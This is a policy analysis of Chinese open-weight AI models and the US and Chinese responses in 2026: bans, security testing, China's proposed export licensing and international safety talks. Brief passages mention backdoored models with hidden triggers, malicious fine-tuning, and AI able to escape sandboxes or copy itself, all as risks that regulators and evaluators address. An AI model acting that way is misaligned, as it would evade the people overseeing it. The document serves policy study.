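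Most companies would rarely notice the censorship in Chinese models, because a model that sorts invoices or repairs software has few occasions to discuss Taiwan. A company can also test for censorship in the languages it uses and, unlike with a closed service, retrain the model to answer differently. Censorship tests measure what models write, not whether readers believe it, so the evidence that this censorship threatens national security is weaker than the evidence that it exists.

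### Long-term dependence

Rogin and Frankel write that Beijing could gain influence over technical standards and safety rules for decades if much of the world builds on Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute points out that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are already built on Chinese models. Chinese developers also tend to offer more permissive licences. Among open models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese ones have an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones.

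Those terms also limit what Beijing could do with its influence. China can stop selling a mineral that American factories need, but it can't switch off a model that a company has already downloaded under a permissive licence, so its leverage is over future versions. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private, so a company that built its products on the largest open Qwen model has to keep using that older model, pay Alibaba for access to the new one, or switch to another developer's model. Other open models are available, but the company would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing. Customers of closed American models face a similar problem if their supplier raises its prices or retires a model.

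### What each claim is about

The five claims depend to different degrees on where a model comes from, whether its weights are public and who operates it:

| Claim | Chinese origin | Open weights | Who runs the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by attackers | Matters if Chinese developers use weaker safeguards | Central, because nobody can cut off a private copy | Matters when attackers use a hosted service |
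| Hidden or insecure behaviour | Central | Make testing easier | Matters because an operator can change a hosted model |
| Exposure of data | Matters if the developer also runs the service | Let users avoid the developer's servers | Central |
| Censorship | Central | Let users retrain the model | Matters if the operator adds its own filters |
| Dependence | Matters for future versions | Keep existing copies available | Matters to customers of the developer's own service |

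Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the Megaspeed listing, told Rogin and Frankel that the problem with open Chinese models is "that they're Chinese", not that they are open. His argument is strong when the concern is insecure code or censorship, but weaker when it is misuse, because Chinese hackers could also use a dangerous American open model.

### Bans, tests and other remedies

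| Remedy | Where it helps most | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Government-device and procurement bans | Official data and government software | Private users and attackers |
| Entity List | Slowing the developer's next model | Models it has already published |
| General ban on use | Insecure code, censorship and dependence in American companies | Attackers and users abroad |
| Security testing | Insecure code, hijacking and censorship | Backdoors with unknown cues |
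| Support for American open models | Dependence and censorship | Attackers, who could use those models too |

Bans on government devices are a good response to the concern about data. The Commerce Department and the Navy block DeepSeek on their devices, which keeps officials from sending documents to its servers. But a device ban doesn't cover a contractor's product that contains a fine-tuned Qwen model on an American server. To find such models, an agency would have to require suppliers to name the model their software uses. Booz Allen's results suggest that government users may get the worst code, which is a good reason to ask.

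Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has also expanded its list of Chinese "military companies" to include Alibaba and Baidu. Beijing retaliated by putting ten American companies, including rare-earth producers, on its export control list and barring nearly 50 US defence contractors from Chinese government procurement.

The Entity List is poorly suited to addressing most of the five claims, because it restricts what Americans sell to a company. Listing DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but an American bank could still download V4 Pro.

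Testing directly addresses insecure code and hijacking. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told Rogin and Frankel that a federal agency should test every model for safety, privacy and resistance to cyber breaches, wherever it comes from. Such tests would also catch unsafe American models and make it easier to trust Chinese models that passed. They would do little to prevent misuse if the agency could only report that a published model was dangerous.

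### Why a ban cannot recall published weights

A ban limits what people may legally do with a model, but it doesn't delete their copies. A similar problem arose on a smaller scale with ARTEX. iTnews reports that its developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies kept circulating, including translated versions and a commercial edition.

Model weights are large files, but anyone with enough storage can copy them. If the US government ordered American sites to remove Kimi K3, people who had already downloaded it could keep running it, and sites abroad could continue to offer it. Users could also rename the file or fine-tune the model. The government would have to decide when a model derived from a Chinese one still counts as Chinese, and the Manhattan Institute counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen alone on Hugging Face.

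A ban would still have a large effect on people who obey it. American hosts would stop offering Chinese models, and most companies would stop using them. The remaining users would move from American hosts, which can monitor their customers, to private copies or foreign services that may monitor them less. Defenders would also lose access to these models. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July only after Anthropic's Fable 5 had failed to help, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

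The government could act more effectively before a model's weights come out, when there are no public copies. But it has no power to stop a Chinese company from publishing them in China.

### US policy from the Action Plan to the Kimi K3 debate

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House treated open models mainly as an opportunity and promoted American ones. It said open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and so had "geostrategic value". It also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

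The same year, a committee of several US agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration then held off because it feared worsening tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), a June report citing Reuters. A senior State Department official had said in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. The delay was for diplomatic reasons, so it doesn't mean that officials had changed their minds about DeepSeek.

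On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing the National Security Agency and two other bodies to define which systems count as "covered frontier models". He also directed the Treasury to oversee a voluntary framework for disclosure and security reviews at leading laboratories. The definition and the framework were both due by 1 August.

Kimi K3 came out while this work was under way. On 22 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that open source was "not open season on American IP" and threatened sanctions and Entity List designations against companies that distil American models on an industrial scale. Intellectual-property theft is separate from all five security claims. It would be a reason to penalise Moonshot even if K3 were safe to use, and a model that Moonshot had trained without it could still be unsafe.

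Bessent and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, reportedly favoured tougher action against Chinese AI companies, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more willing to keep their models available. Opponents of a crackdown feared that it would hurt American developers and leave the rest of the world's market to China.

A White House official told Rogin and Frankel that the voluntary framework was finished by the deadline but gave no details. A voluntary framework for leading laboratories has little influence over Moonshot or DeepSeek. It would also be incomplete for an American open model unless reviewers tested altered versions of the model. The November rule on rented computing restricts what Chinese developers can rent but not which models Americans can use.

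### The industry letter and Anthropic's position

Twenty-five companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an open letter to US policymakers, on 24 July. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM and CrowdStrike, according to The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026). The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that more than 200 start-ups had written to Kratsios and Lutnick two days earlier, warning that a ban could weaken the start-ups and create a monopoly of AI giants.

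The 25 companies argued that open models increase competition and keep customers from being locked into one provider. They conceded that people can modify open models after release, but said openness lets more teams find and repair flaws. They added that closed models aren't automatically safe, because attackers can breach or misuse them and outsiders may not be able to see when they fail.

According to NDTV Profit's *Kimi Effect?*, they asked the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also distinguished ordinary distillation from the unlawful extraction of proprietary technology.

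The letter mentions neither Moonshot nor China. It responds to general objections to open weights but doesn't address censorship or insecure code for government users, so someone could accept every argument in it and still want the Pentagon to avoid Qwen. Nvidia and Microsoft also have a commercial interest in open models. CrowdStrike signed in July and published its findings on Vapor Panda in October. A security company can consistently value open models for defence and warn that attackers use them.

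*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories. OpenAI and Google signed later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had taken no part in discussions with the administration about banning Chinese open models, and that having more models was a good thing.

Rogin and Frankel don't name Anthropic among the later signatories, but its actions suggest its position more clearly. It keeps its own weights private, accuses Chinese developers of distilling Claude, and urges other American companies to block the practice. Those measures protect closed models from copying, and a company could support them without wanting to ban open models. Anthropic also competes with cheap open models and was preparing to go public that summer, so it had a commercial reason not to sign, and possibly a safety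 reason too.

### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

The leading American laboratories are asking Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any laboratory claiming this protection should have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

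The regular schedule is meant to address dependence, since American open releases are voluntary and irregular and a company that builds on one can't count on a successor. The institute also expects competition among hosts to keep prices near the cost of computing, as it does for Chinese models. Customers who switched would avoid Chinese censorship and any insecure behaviour specific to Chinese models. The independent evaluation matters because attackers would gain another model to choose from.

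The institute says these models must be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. It thinks such models are possible but admits that the range meeting all three conditions is narrow.

Timing narrows the national-security argument for releasing American weights. UK AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at 6 to 10 months in 2025, and the lag has since shrunk. Suppose Chinese open-weight models trail American closed models by four months in general ability. If an American lab publishes a model's weights six months after launching it as a closed service, developers will already have had an equally good Chinese model for two months. If the lab publishes after three months, it beats the Chinese model by a month but gives up most of its period of exclusive sales, and defenders get less time to prepare.

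The requirements that a model be strong and that it be safe also conflict in programming, where much of the demand is. A model good enough to win programmers away from Qwen or Kimi will probably be good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software too. Publishing its weights would also make distillation harder to prevent.

If a laboratory loses its antitrust protection when its model fails the evaluation, it has a strong reason to press the evaluators for a pass, but if it keeps the protection, it could go on cooperating with competitors without publishing anything. Congress could instead let the laboratory substitute a smaller or older model that passes. That would preserve the schedule without forcing a dangerous release, but fewer developers would switch from Chinese models to the substitute.

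## China's controls on its models, and talks on common rules

The Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, which the United States can't do. Because officials in Beijing could have prevented the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster (2026) infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that they didn't see any of the three as an unacceptable risk. In October 2026 China proposed rules that would require developers to get a licence before exporting the weights of some advanced models.

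### Content rules and their limits

China's older AI rules mainly govern what a service may tell people in China. Companies must file security assessments before offering many AI services to the public. Webster describes the rules for services hosted in China as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. He doubts that officials fear dissidents who use open models, because Chinese platforms verify their users' identities and the government could probably trace anyone who tried to reach a large audience.

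These rules also affect the weights, because developers train some political limits into their models.

The rules do much less about hacking, and the Future of Life Institute found none that explicitly covered dangers such as biological weapons. Moonshot published Kimi K3 after the model had attempted every attack that UK AISI and CAISI gave it, so weak safeguards against hacking evidently didn't prevent its release.

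Export law could have filled the gap. Exporters can normally send technology out of China freely once they have registered the contract, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The government keeps a catalogue of exceptions, which are either banned from export or need a licence. It added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Later additions were mostly related to rare earths, magnets and battery materials, until officials turned to AI models in 2026.

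### Open source and security in official policy

In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping supported both openness and control. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The first of his four views on AI was about openness and innovation, and the second was about being more aware of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. He ended by calling for better measures against loss of control.

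Webster warns against reading the speech as an unconditional endorsement of open weights. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. The 2023 regulation on generative AI also requires the state to give equal emphasis to development and security. Mandarin has one word for both "safety" and "security", so a promise of "secure" AI can refer to dangerous capabilities, political control or both.

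China's planning ministry also linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Officials had been in private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai since June. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* adds that the Commerce Ministry discussed limiting foreign downloads of weights while letting overseas customers use the models as a service.

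Leaders of Chinese laboratories nonetheless reported no pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the conference where Xi spoke. The October proposal was milder than the strictest of those options.

### The export proposal of 16 October 2026

商务部 (2026), China's Commerce Ministry, published the proposal jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Of the AI technologies, it would ban exports of six and require a licence for 17. The entries that matter most to model developers are:

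| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI that writes, adapts and disguises malicious code | Ban |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Licence |
| Models trained on China's "core data" | Ban |
| Models trained on China's "important data" | Licence, with exceptions |
| Advanced agents for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure | Ban |
| Other advanced agents | Licence |
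| Core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights | Licence |

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the ban on hacking tools covers technology that meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. According to Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, the covered technology includes AI that is highly successful at running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes or copying itself.

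It isn't clear how the ban would apply to a general-purpose model that is also good at hacking. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest it may matter whether a system is designed specifically or mainly for sensitive targets. If so, the ban would cover a program like ARTEX more clearly than a model like GLM-5.3, which can write software for anyone. If the ban applies based on ability alone, Z.ai might have to make its next model worse at building attacks before it could publish the weights.

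None of the AI entries that Akin lists concerns a model's knowledge of biology. The proposal would separately ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the exceptions for other biomedical platforms don't apply to this ban. However, the summaries don't suggest that a developer would have to test whether its model could explain these techniques.

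The entries on training data could affect a model of any size. China's cyberspace regulator defines "important data" broadly, as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. "Core data" is more sensitive still. A developer that used important data could avoid this licence requirement if the data was already legally public, or if it made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and met further conditions, including that the model doesn't reproduce it. Outsiders can't check any of this without seeing the training data.

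### The three tests for advanced models

A model counts as advanced if it meets any one of three tests, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

The licence requirement then covers the model's weights, source code, architecture and important intermediate versions, as well as methods for training it or running it faster.

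The first test copies its threshold of 10²⁶ calculations from American rules, including California's SB 53. It would not affect any developer yet, because the largest Chinese training runs are estimated at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold.

The size test covers more models because many Chinese developers build models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, suggests that it has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion at a time. At six calculations per active parameter per token, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ calculations, but it meets the size test regardless of how much training it received.

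The ranking test is the vaguest. It refers to mainstream testing organisations and large platforms in China and abroad, but names none of them. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, the number of requests it handles, its training efficiency or its safety. A developer whose model did unusually well on a safety ranking might therefore need a licence that a competitor with a less safe model could avoid.

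### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash under the tests

| Test | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ calculations | Below | Below |
| 2 trillion parameters | Above | Below |
| Global top ten | Third on the Artificial Analysis ranking in July | First by use on OpenRouter in October |

Kimi K3's size would be enough to require a licence, while V4.1-Flash would need one only if officials accept OpenRouter as a large platform. Colville thinks they might, because Chinese state media already cite OpenRouter as evidence of a model's popularity abroad.

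The proposal excludes technology that has entered the public domain, so it would not cover either model's published weights. Moonshot would still need a licence to share its private training code with a foreign partner.

A ranking by use could easily miss a model whose developer publishes the weights at launch, because nobody has used the model yet. If the developer starts with a hosted service, as Moonshot did with K3, the model could qualify before its weights come out. For a model whose weights are released at launch, the ranking would matter more for later transfers of related technology. For example, four days after the proposal came out, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that makes AI models run more efficiently. Colville argues that DeepInfer could need a licence because it speeds up a model that ranks first on OpenRouter.

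Rankings also change quickly. K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis ranking by mid-September. A developer might need a licence one month and not the next, even though the model hadn't changed.

### When a developer would need a licence

The rules depend on how the technology leaves China. For a model that needs a licence, the ministry's statement and the proposal treat the main routes differently:

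| What the developer does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users through an API, app or website | No licence |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the customer's device | No licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Possibly an automatic licence |
| Privately gives the weights to a foreign company | Ordinary licence, unless an exception applies |

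Publishing weights appears to count as an export, because an open release needs at least an automatic licence. Once the weights are published, the public-domain exclusion lets anyone use them without further permission. Automatic licences are for technologies in the restricted category, so a developer apparently couldn't get one for the banned hacking tools.

The ministry says automatic approval will let companies export almost as soon as they report. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences, though automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. A two-week wait would be slightly longer than the 11 days between Kimi K3's hosted launch and the release of its weights, so a developer that applied at launch could fit the wait into a normal schedule.

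Sharing weights with foreign partners before publication could be harder. A developer that wanted to send hosting companies the weights early so they could prepare might have to wait for an ordinary licence. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Colville's warning that compliance work could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud companies.

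The same problem affects safety testing. UK AISI and CAISI could still test a model through Moonshot's hosted service without a licence. But a foreign evaluator needs the weights for most tampering tests, and sending them abroad before release would count as an export. Under the proposal, joint research that uses foreign resources would get automatic licences. This might cover such a test, but the proposal doesn't mention safety evaluations.

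### Registration before the final rules

The licensing rules are only a proposal, but a registration requirement took effect the day it was published. Until the final catalogue takes effect, a company must register any export of the listed technologies in advance, including exports it had already begun. According to China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部), the requirement covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and placing its owner under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

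The company has to decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. It then registers the export by telling the ministry who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much the export is worth. Registration does not require officials to approve the export. ChinaTalk found no earlier draft revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and thinks the government wants better data before deciding what to license.

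A social media account run by China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. They therefore needed at most six days. This is limited evidence of how quickly automatic licences would be granted, because the broadcaster had an interest in making the new system look easy and registration is simpler than licensing. Moonshot also published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights while registration was in force.

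The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December. On 20 November Akin described the scope of the controls as unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, describes them as a proposal. On 30 November the ministry issued separate export controls on some legged robots, according to the Singapore newspaper Zaobao, but those don't cover language models.

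### Why Beijing might want these controls

The ministry says its main reason is to prevent misuse. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson warns that non-state actors could use AI-generated malicious code to attack critical infrastructure and government systems. The ban on hacking tools fits this explanation, as does the exclusion for hosted access, because a developer can monitor its own service and close accounts.

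A desire to prevent misuse explains the three tests less well, because none of them measures danger directly. A model with 1.5 trillion parameters may be better at hacking than one with 2.5 trillion, and a popular model may be harmless. If officials mainly wanted to keep dangerous weights away from criminals, they would also have little reason to promise developers automatic licences to publish them. An export ban also doesn't stop hackers inside China, including the group CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda.

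Protecting intellectual property explains more of the proposal. Under the controls, a developer could keep publishing weights but would need permission to transfer its private training methods. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say the catalogue should prevent core technologies from leaving the country.

Officials also worry about foreign companies buying Chinese start-ups. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore, but the deal was reversed after a Chinese security review. ChinaTalk argues that the new rules would require an export licence for a similar sale, even if the company had moved to Singapore.

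Xi said in a 2020 speech that intellectual property bears on national security, so the motives of protecting technology and protecting the country can't be fully separated. They would still lead to different decisions about a harmless but valuable model.

China could also use the controls as leverage against the United States. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 describes Chinese technology as a bargaining tool to match American chip controls. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told Bloomberg that Beijing was showing it would not stay passive while relations with the West became steadier. The ministry says the measures aren't aimed at any country.

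China has already shown that it can use slow licensing to disrupt trade. After it introduced licences for rare earths in April 2025, approval delays severely reduced supplies abroad. Colville thinks officials currently want to monitor open releases more than block them, but the same system would let them delay or stop a release later. They would have less power over models than over rare earths, because foreign companies could keep using models they had already downloaded.

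Concern about misuse most convincingly explains the hacking ban, and protecting intellectual property best explains the controls on training methods. It is harder to show that the controls are meant to give China leverage until officials refuse or delay a licence for an open model that poses no obvious danger.

### How developers might respond

A developer with a large unpublished model has a reason to release it before the final rules take effect, because the weights would then be in the public domain and would never need a licence. ChinaTalk identifies this incentive, which could lead a company to cut testing short. Few companies would give up two months of testing to avoid a two-week wait for a licence, but they might if they expected officials to refuse one.

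The releases since October don't show a clear rush to publish weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the proposal, but it was already releasing models on a fast schedule. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without publishing the weights.

A developer could also choose to stay just below 2 trillion parameters. Going from 2.05 trillion to 1.95 trillion would make a model only about 5% smaller. The developer could make up for the smaller size with more training, and the resulting model might be just as dangerous and slightly cheaper for an attacker to run. But not every company will want to keep its models below 2 trillion parameters. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion.

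Rankings are harder to control, but a company could keep a model off public leaderboards until it had published the weights. It might also refuse to let independent evaluators publish scores, including safety scores, before release. Other companies might decide the publicity from a high ranking is worth the paperwork.

The hacking ban could encourage developers to make two versions of a model, keeping one with strong hacking skills on their own servers for approved customers in China and publishing a weaker one for everyone else. Tencent and Moonshot reportedly reduced the hacking abilities of models they released in November. They may have been preparing for the ban, although nobody has reported that either company kept a stronger version for Chinese customers.

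A split like this would work only if the stronger version stayed private, since a model that anyone in China can download will soon reach users abroad. The split would also protect foreigners only if, once the ability was removed, users couldn't easily restore it, so refusal training alone wouldn't be enough.

### Draft standards for open-model releases

China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them, according to Homeland Security News Wire. It isn't yet clear whether the rules will require developers to test their models or only to use suitable licences and documentation.

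A standard could cover dangers that the export proposal leaves out. It could apply to models below 2 trillion parameters, require a tampering test before publication and limit how much help a model can give with biological weapons. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already describes a method that Chinese companies can use to set such limits. If the new standard is voluntary, though, developers could ignore the expensive parts, as most of them have done with earlier safety frameworks.

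### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The US government calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

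The channel and the dialogue commit the two governments to talk, but don't require them to test or withhold open models. The channel could still help with some kinds of misuse. If American investigators found hackers using DeepSeek's hosted service, they could tell Beijing, and DeepSeek could close the accounts. But if the hackers were running downloaded weights, the two governments could only warn likely victims and share information about the attack.

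Common rules would have to address each side's suspicion of the other's motives. In its statement on the export proposal, the ministry said China wants to work with other countries, on equal terms, to prevent the uncontrolled spread of AI and the loss of control over it. American officials have focused more on distillation, which Chinese officials defend as a standard technique. An agreement on tampering tests might be easier to reach, because neither country would have to give up open releases or settle the dispute over distillation first.

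### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will be based, on 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general present. Homeland Security News Wire describes WAICO as a way to spread Chinese AI abroad, but adds that it can also limit access to open models.

The October proposal gives this idea some support. China promises to make it easier to export technology that WAICO members need for training people, sharing technology and writing rules together, according to the ministry's statement reproduced by IT之家. A member might therefore get a restricted model's training methods more easily than a country outside the organisation. This would ease China's own controls, but reports of WAICO's founding don't describe any duty on members to test open models or limit their release.

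The benefit of membership also depends on how China treats non-members. If automatic licences work as promised, anyone can download new Chinese weights, and membership will matter mainly for technology that developers keep private. If licensing becomes slow, members' easier access would give other countries a stronger reason to join.

### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which followed a meeting on AI safety research in May. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe it as "a scientific consensus" on research priorities and "not a policy document". Of the three efforts, it is the most specific about open weights and the only one that doesn't involve a government promise.

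It recommends research on five subjects:

- tests of the worst that someone could do with a model, including after malicious fine-tuning, before its release;
- filters for training data, which it calls the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove;
- methods that make a model reliably forget dangerous abilities;
- ways to trace harmful models back to their source;
- preparation for misuse, since prevention can't be relied on after the weights are public.

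Bengio and colleagues argue that competitors would lose little by sharing much of this work, because it protects all of them and doesn't reveal how they make their models more capable. This is fairly convincing for test methods and provenance tools, but less so for data filters, because a developer's choice of training data is one of the secrets it most wants to keep.

The contributors came from both Chinese and Western developers, including Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, Shanghai AI Laboratory, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. None is listed as affiliated with DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Mistral, so some of the most important open-weight developers may have had no part in writing the document. Stephen Casper, one of the three lead writers, also led the earlier survey of ten open-weight developers' safeguards, so the two documents' similar recommendations are not independent evidence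 that the methods work.

No company has to follow the consensus. It is intended to guide research funding and standards, and it acknowledges that better methods won't be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them. China's standards body could adopt the recommendation on worst-case testing without waiting for a treaty. An official from the EU's AI Office was among the contributors, so European rules could eventually include the same test.
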